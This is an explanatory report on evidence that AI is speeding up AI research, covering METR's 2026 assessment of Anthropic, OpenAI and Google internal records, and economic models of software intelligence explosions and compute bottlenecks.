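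Suppose AI doesn't speed up a programmer's usual work but cuts the time to build a dashboard from ten hours to one. Each dashboard is worth as much as two hours of usual work, so nobody would have built one by hand. With AI, the programmer spends two hours of an eight-hour day building two dashboards. Uplift is 1× on the old tasks and 10× on the new ones. The day's work is worth 6 + 4 = 10 hours of usual work instead of 8, so its value is only 1.25× what it was.

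METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median worker reported a 3× gain in speed, but median estimates of the gain in value were 1.4× to 2×. METR is sceptical even of the value estimates. Asking about value removes one source of exaggeration, but people still have to guess what they would have achieved without AI.

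Using AI to save time on one task can also create work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* cites records of 22,000 developers in which individual output rose, but bugs per developer, incidents per code change and time spent reviewing code all grew several times faster. A trial that measures time only until a developer submits the code would miss most of these effects. METR's 2025 trial included the developer's time on revisions after review, but not the reviewer's time.

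Kwa (2026), in an analysis of Anthropic's code output, points out that coding is only part of an AI researcher's job. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 1.8 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.2 times as fast (1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 1.8)), unless the researcher can replace some of the other work with more coding. Experiments also need chips, and faster coding does not increase the supply of them.

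Trials are also slow compared with the technology. METR published its follow-up six months after starting it, and at the growth rate it estimated in January 2026, time horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold over those six months. A trial of a whole research programme would take even longer. It would need many comparable AI laboratories, some of them willing to work without AI for a year or more, and the laboratories working without AI would still learn from what the others published.

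## Records from inside AI companies

A company's own history is an imperfect substitute for a trial that nobody is likely to run. If the company's models began to improve faster once its researchers had capable agents, and no other change was large enough to explain the difference, AI probably caused the speedup. Only the companies have the data for this comparison. They choose what to disclose, and they have a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released some of the data in the autumn of 2026.

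### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

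The main measure METR could publish was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. METR compared AECI's growth before and after October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4× |
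| Overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Most, but not all, of the people at METR who worked on the assessment shared it, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Accounts of the report disagree about when the earlier period began. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both give March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the twelve months before October 2025. The longer period is very probably correct, since Cotra did not work on the project and was summarising it in passing. If Anthropic was already speeding up during 2025, the twelve-month baseline would show a faster starting pace and therefore a smaller acceleration.

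The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15 (29 / 1.9). The scores Kaplan published for older models fit this. On the same index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 eight months later, a rate of 15 points a year.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The published AECI result is therefore only part of the basis for METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private case is stronger.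 That may be so, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check either point.

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the reason. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had already passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

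METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With an interval of 1.5× to 2.8×, no available measurement could distinguish 1.97× from 2×, so any threshold set at exactly 2× leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

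### A jump or a steeper trend

Anthropic's scores rose by about 29 points in the year to October 2026, up from about 15 points a year before that. If the underlying rate of progress doubled, scores should rise by about another 29 points in the following year. But the extra 14 points could also have come from a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger type of model than its Opus series. In that case, progress should return to about 15 points a year.

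*Over eight months of progress in two* had raised this possibility when Mythos Preview came out. It argued that a larger model could produce a temporary gain, which would fade as training compute returned to its usual trend. It also suggested that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's.

The main evidence that progress has sped up, and not just jumped once, comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that scores jumped at Mythos and otherwise grew at the old rate. But the unreleased models' scores keep rising steeply after that jump. Including the latest of these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7×, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9×.

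However, a jump combined with a smaller change of slope also fits the data quite well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that, with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Because a new model takes time to affect research, dprkay also tried placing the change of slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69. On a baseline of 15 points a year, both ratios give roughly 25 points a year. That is much closer to METR's 29 than to the 15 that a jump alone would imply.

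The unreleased models may also add less evidence than one would expect from how many there are. Two of them have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of theirs, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one underlying model. If so, the two scores in each pair are not independent measurements. All the scores also have large error bars.

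METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That is hard to reconcile with a jump due to model size, and it is consistent with Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10²⁶ operations. dprkay still finds a jump hard to dismiss because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out at about the same time. One possible explanation is that Mythos Preview was on the usual compute trend while Opus 4.7 fell well below it. METR has seen the training compute figures that would settle this, but they are not public.

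### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

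Suppose that the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would have risen to only 1.18. AI would therefore make Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 / 1.18), and hiring, better data and new methods would explain the rest. In the published interviews, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another said their favoured interpretation was a non-AI factor, whose name Anthropic redacted.

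nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, offers a more specific alternative. The acceleration of the whole frontier in 2024 was, on this account, mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their growth roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in Epoch AI's public index without any internal models. Each company has therefore had one doubling of its rate, at different times, and the rate of the frontier as a whole has not doubled twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should not also be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

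This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4× when it covers all developers, because the baseline would then already include OpenAI's faster progress. METR proposes two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The reinforcement learning (RL) account and METR's are partly compatible, since METR accepts that other factors helped start the acceleration. RL could have started it, and AI could now be sustaining it. But the two accounts imply different trends. After OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, its scores rose at a roughly constant new rate. If Anthropic's acceleration has the same cause, its scores should also keep rising at a constant rate, whereas help from ever better AI should make the rate increase. dprkay suspects that this increase has begun, with a speed-up of about 1.5×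 for much of 2026 and about 2× only recently. With so few models and such large errors, it will take at least several more releases to tell whether it has.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged (added to the shared code) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Tom's Hardware gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would imply an even larger increase since 2024, because that period's average includes the first year of growth.

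Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Claude writes much of the code while an engineer directs and reviews it.

Kwa argues that the count is informative all the same. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The reasoning can be seen in two simple cases. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, nobody has a reason to write eight times as much code without also doing eight times as much of everything else, so output rises eightfold. If extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, a common formula is

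research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a),

where a is the share of coding in the work. With a = 0.4 and no change in the other work, output rises by 8^0.4, or 2.3×.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If half of the new code is padding, the true increase is fourfold and the second case gives 4^0.4, or 1.7×. Kwa presents the argument as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree. The speed-up for researchers also differs from the speed-up in AI progress as a whole. Cotra calculates that doubling the overall pace might take a labour uplift of around 10×, close to the 12× or so that Anthropic staff informally report.

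Other Anthropic figures have risen even faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Like the task in METR's November pilot, this test suits AI unusually well. Anthropic published these unaudited figures within days of filing to sell shares to the public.

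Anthropic has also published a chart showing how much of its internal work AI does at each of several levels of automation. Level 5, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. Some commentators extended the chart's lines and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that delegating tasks, automating a whole process and making faster progress are separate things. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task that can be specified.

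### OpenAI's and Google's records

OpenAI published two accounts of its own research in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. In September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

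The November account gives success rates on work that researchers had handed over to agents. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) and reports from other outlets led with that figure. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

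The intern announcement and the 46% figure can both be true, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than half of those that take three hours. In METR's curves for individual models, success also falls only gradually as tasks get longer. OpenAI's 25% success on inference code and Anthropic's 76% on its hardest coding tasks are not comparable, because each company chose its own tasks and standard of success.

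OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. dprkay reads one of the September charts as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Udinmwen gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day in November. These are probably list prices, and dprkay guesses that the true cost is about a tenth of that. The sums show how much researchers want to use agents, but they don't measure the resulting research.

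Google came to a more modest conclusion about itself. The safety report for its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google is automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved. This does not contradict METR's finding, because the two companies may differ, but it makes it risky to assume that a twofold speed-up at Anthropic applies to the whole industry.

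### Do company records contradict the benchmarks?

Naam argues that the data from OpenAI and Google discredit forecasts based on benchmark trends. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside each company (its 80% time horizon) with the length that benchmarks imply. Because METR's direct measurements had become unreliable for the best models, he uses estimates of METR's time horizons converted from scores on Epoch AI's index. These put the frontier's 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

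A fairer comparison uses the index scores of the models the companies were actually running. The ratios are then 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, with a benchmark horizon of a little over six hours. Naam also compares the data with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend implies. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

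Naam discusses three replies from critics. One concerns the choice of index, since he converts his benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's index, which may not be the best starting point. But 5 points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a 33-fold error would require the score to be about 25 points too high, which is more than the gain from GPT-4o to o3. METR's estimate also supports the conversion. On GPT-5's curve, the 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 36 hours, close to METR's estimate of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra.

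Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This affects whether data from OpenAI and Google can cast doubt on METR's findings about Anthropic, but it doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points on the public index, or about a threefold difference in horizon, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead. Naam sharply criticises Anthropic for not publishing task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

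The third reply is that some of the tasks in the company records are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot work, or that requires access the agent doesn't have. If a share q of tasks is impossible whatever their length, then

observed success = (1 − q) × p(t),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a possible task that takes a person time t. This has a drastic effect at 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of 36 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's should complete nearly 99% of 12-minute tasks. If 19% of tasks are impossible, the observed rate is 80%, and the 80% horizon falls from over six hours to 12 minutes. With 20% or more, there would be no 80% horizon at all.

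Impossible tasks can't explain the results for longer tasks as easily. The same model should complete about 88% of three-hour tasks, or 71% if 19% of tasks are impossible. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks in that range. Nearly half of the longer tasks would have to be impossible to account for the whole shortfall. So there is still a real gap between benchmarks and company work, but Naam's choice of the 80% level exaggerates it. A success rate of 46% at about three hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two and a half hours, about one-fifteenth of the benchmark figure.

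Much of even that gap could arise because the two horizons measure different people's time. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI counts the hours its own researchers would need. In METR's small experiment with its own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the same ratio applies at OpenAI, two and a half hours for one of its researchers would correspond to 12 to 45 hours for a newcomer, a range that includes the benchmark estimate. Naam is still right that a company will be badly disappointed if it takes a horizon of a working week to mean a week of its own experts' work.

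His claim about slow growth is weaker. The horizon measured at 80% success would fall by more than half if the share of impossible tasks rose from 18% to 19%, so a slight change in what researchers delegate could hide several months of progress. Researchers probably also delegate harder work as agents improve, which would hold success rates down. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is less sensitive to such changes, and it rose quickly, from 23% to 46%. That multiplies the odds of success by 2.8, which corresponds to a horizon about 3.6 times as long on a curve as steep as GPT-5's. If the later figure dates from October, the horizon doubled roughly every four months, close to METR's benchmark trend.

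## Models of whether AI progress will accelerate or slow

The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic could be the start of a much larger acceleration, or it could fade once AI has found the easier improvements. Economists and AI researchers have modeled what would determine which happens. Their models largely share the same condition for a lasting acceleration, but nobody has good measurements of the numbers that determine whether AI research meets it.

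### The feedback argument

The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 version Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

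*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that an intelligence explosion may not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of improvement as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, notes that recalcitrance might rise in the same proportion. The two then cancel out, and intelligence grows by only a fixed amount each year.

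Most current work is about the software feedback loop, in which better AI does more AI research, which improves AI further without extra hardware. This loop could be fast because developers can put a better model to work almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. A modest speed-up is much easier to achieve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that even real gains over a few generations of models do not imply that progress will keep accelerating.

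### The standard model

Most models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of technology:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β) × R^λ.

Here A is the level of software, such as the factor by which the compute needed for a task has fallen since a base year. R is research effort and c is a constant. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

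Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration in terms of the returns to research, r = λ / β. If r is above 1, growth speeds up and can become hyperbolic, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains. If r is below 1, growth gradually slows, even as AI does more research.

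The table compares a case calculated by Chan and colleagues to an invented case in which λ is below β. Both start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which matches the rate of 6× a year in the *Rosetta Stone* paper.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.70, β = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 76% | 123% |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
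| Sixth doubling | 1.2 months | 12.7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 107 months |

In both cases, software ends up 512 times as efficient. By that point, progress in the first case is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so improvements that would originally have taken a year take about five weeks. In the second case, progress has slowed to less than a sixth of its original pace.

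How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so their ratio, r, is not enough to predict it. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, while Jones's model limits λ to at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the pace takes about 23 months to increase tenfold, instead of 17.

Taken literally, the first case reaches infinite efficiency after 19 months. Nobody expects this, since software must eventually run into physical limits, which will push r below 1. The time needed for training could also limit the loop's speed much earlier. The ninth doubling takes two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that progress can only become infinite by a finite date if this time shrinks rapidly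 towards zero. With a fixed generation time, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would always remain finite. Developers might shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by using more efficient methods to finish training sooner. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much time either approach could save.

The calculation also leaves out a possible jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million human workers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than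 today's.

### Estimating the returns to research

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that fields from agriculture to drug development need ever more research to keep progressing at the same rate. This shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1. To keep Moore's law going, chipmakers needed about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Effort therefore doubled about 4.2 times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. But Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. The returns to labour alone, which matter for a software feedback loop, would be lower.

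For AI software, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, which they used as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields included values well below 1.

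Papers are a poor measure of effort. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out work on computer vision that inspired parts of today's language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's compute and staff since late 2022. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort. With growth rates as natural logarithms and a weight of two thirds on compute,

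r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The 1.1 stands for efficiency growth of 3× a year. If efficiency instead grows 10× a year, Ho's later best guess for all stages of training, r is 2.0. So the same method can predict either a fading or an explosive loop, depending on which published efficiency figure it uses.

All these estimates also come from years when compute grew rapidly. Some of what they count as research progress may have been possible only because of larger training runs, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including those could raise r.

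Another weakness of the standard model is its assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids this by separating two kinds of improvement. Efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research tasks that AI can already perform, and capability lets AI perform a larger share of them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. In this model, acceleration lasts only if the returns on both are above 1.

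Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, partly from the growth of METR's time horizons. He estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When he varied all the inputs within their likely errors, 49% of the simulations produced an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency growth. The simulations also assume that compute for experiments and training never becomes a bottleneck, so 49% is too high if the objections in the next part are right.

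*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works instead with points on the capability index. The loop sustains itself if

returns to research × extra research effort per point × 6.5 > 1,

where 6.5 is the number of points that models gain when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort have both grown 3× a year, which makes the returns equal to 1. A model that is one point better must then raise research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if AI had given no help at all at the start of that period and made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive by the end, as they reported, the gain would be only 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The paper concludes that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but is getting stronger.

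With an efficiency figure of 10× a year, the returns would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, below the reported gain. But that gain is probably exaggerated, and engineers' time is only part of research effort. Research effort may also have grown much faster than 3×. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

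A loop that meets the condition today may stop meeting it, because AI can help much more with some parts of AI development than with others. If two necessary processes each account for half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, the total falls by almost half. Further progress then depends on the other process. The paper calls this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

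### The compute objection

Researchers usually have to test their ideas by training models, and a larger AI workforce does not bring more chips. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however much labour there is.

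Davidson gives an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a standard formula:

research effort = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is compute for experiments, L is labour, w is the weight on compute, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. If ρ is −0.2, the labour term approaches zero as L grows, so research can speed up by a factor of at most w^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times, close to Davidson's figure of about 30. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the limit is under 8 times. A compute bottleneck could therefore prevent an endless explosion but still allow a very large speed-up.

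Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets cheaper compared with staff, and companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The researchers fitted

ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

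to 27 yearly observations and found a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute.

They then considered the possibility that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve. In this version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

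The two versions give different results because chips became much cheaper relative to staff, while experiments at the scale of the largest models became more expensive. If the second version is right, a software explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find over time (a β below zero). In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

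The data can't determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct records of research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same for every company and year. But a fixed ratio also implies that the number of frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

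Even the middle case, with σ equal to 1, is unfavourable to an explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that r must then be multiplied by labour's share of research, which they put at one third. This lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. An r above 1 is therefore enough for an explosion only if labour can replace compute fairly easily.

Better researchers might also need fewer or smaller experiments. They could choose experiments more carefully, use less compute in each one, or learn more from small training runs, as developers already do with scaling laws. Chan and colleagues add that some progress may need no experiments at all. However, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Whether AI can get around this problem is still mostly a matter of judgement.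 Randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute would provide much better evidence than company budgets do.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding about Anthropic. She estimates in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, the company's researchers must be working about 10× faster.

The first step is from overall progress to software. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to provide the whole increase in the growth of effective compute:

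required software speed-up = 2 + ln(compute growth) / ln(efficiency growth).

With compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 6×, software must improve 2.9 times as fast as before. If efficiency grows only 3× a year, software must improve 3.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up may be smaller and AI may not have caused all of it. The lower end looks reasonable, because if AI makes Anthropic's progress only 1.6 times as fast, as METR's guess about AI's share implies, software has to improve a little over twice as fast.

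Next, Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so that research effort is proportional to √(L × K). If compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. This result is very sensitive to the weights. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third on labour, labour has to rise by the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times.

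Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. To account for this, Cotra raises her estimate to perhaps 10×, which she calls very uncertain. For a rough check using the standard model, suppose that λ and β are both 1, that software used to improve 3× a year, and that it has improved faster for six months.

| | Software twice as fast | Software three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Labour needed at first | 4× | 9× |
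| Software after six months, compared with the old trend | 1.7× | 3× |
| Extra labour needed because ideas are harder to find | 3× | 9× |
| Total labour needed | 12× | 81× |

Under these assumptions, Cotra's 10× is thus close to the lowest total her range implies. The total would be lower if the period of fast progress were shorter or if ideas became harder to find at a slower rate. With β at 0.5, the totals are 7× and 27×.

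Cotra finds her estimate surprisingly close to the 12× that Anthropic staff informally report. The agreement only weakly supports her estimate, because such self-reports tend to be inflated and her calculation could easily have given a very different number. She compares a 10× uplift to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is far more valuable than ten times as many staff. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much.

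Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the gains will compound, but her second step makes compounding harder. If labour has a weight of one half, and AI labour grows only in proportion to software efficiency, r must exceed 2 for software alone to keep accelerating. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all below 2. Cotra's scenario is still possible, because Anthropic's compute is growing too, and because a more capable AI may add more to research than extra copies of the old one.

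Other forecasts are more modest. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Such forecasts depend heavily on how the model is built. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the same group as *AI 2027*, moved the group's median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, mostly because of a better model of how AI speeds up AI research and less because of new evidence.

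### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only thing that limits better algorithms. They put this compute in place of R in the standard equation. If it grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate of λ / β times its own. Growth in compute therefore helps twice, by enlarging training runs and by improving the algorithms. If the time horizon also rises as a power of effective compute, then

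growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute.

Suppose that horizons double every 3.6 months while compute grows 5× a year. If the growth rate of compute fell by half, to about 2.2× (√5) a year, horizons would double every 7.2 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and horizons in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for models trained on more or less data than optimal. The relationship levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive. They also tested only whether compute raises horizons, not whether algorithms would stop improving without more compute.

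Compute growth could slow even if investors remain willing to pay, because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, while a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. A new factory for the most advanced chips would cost about $300 billion and take four to five years.

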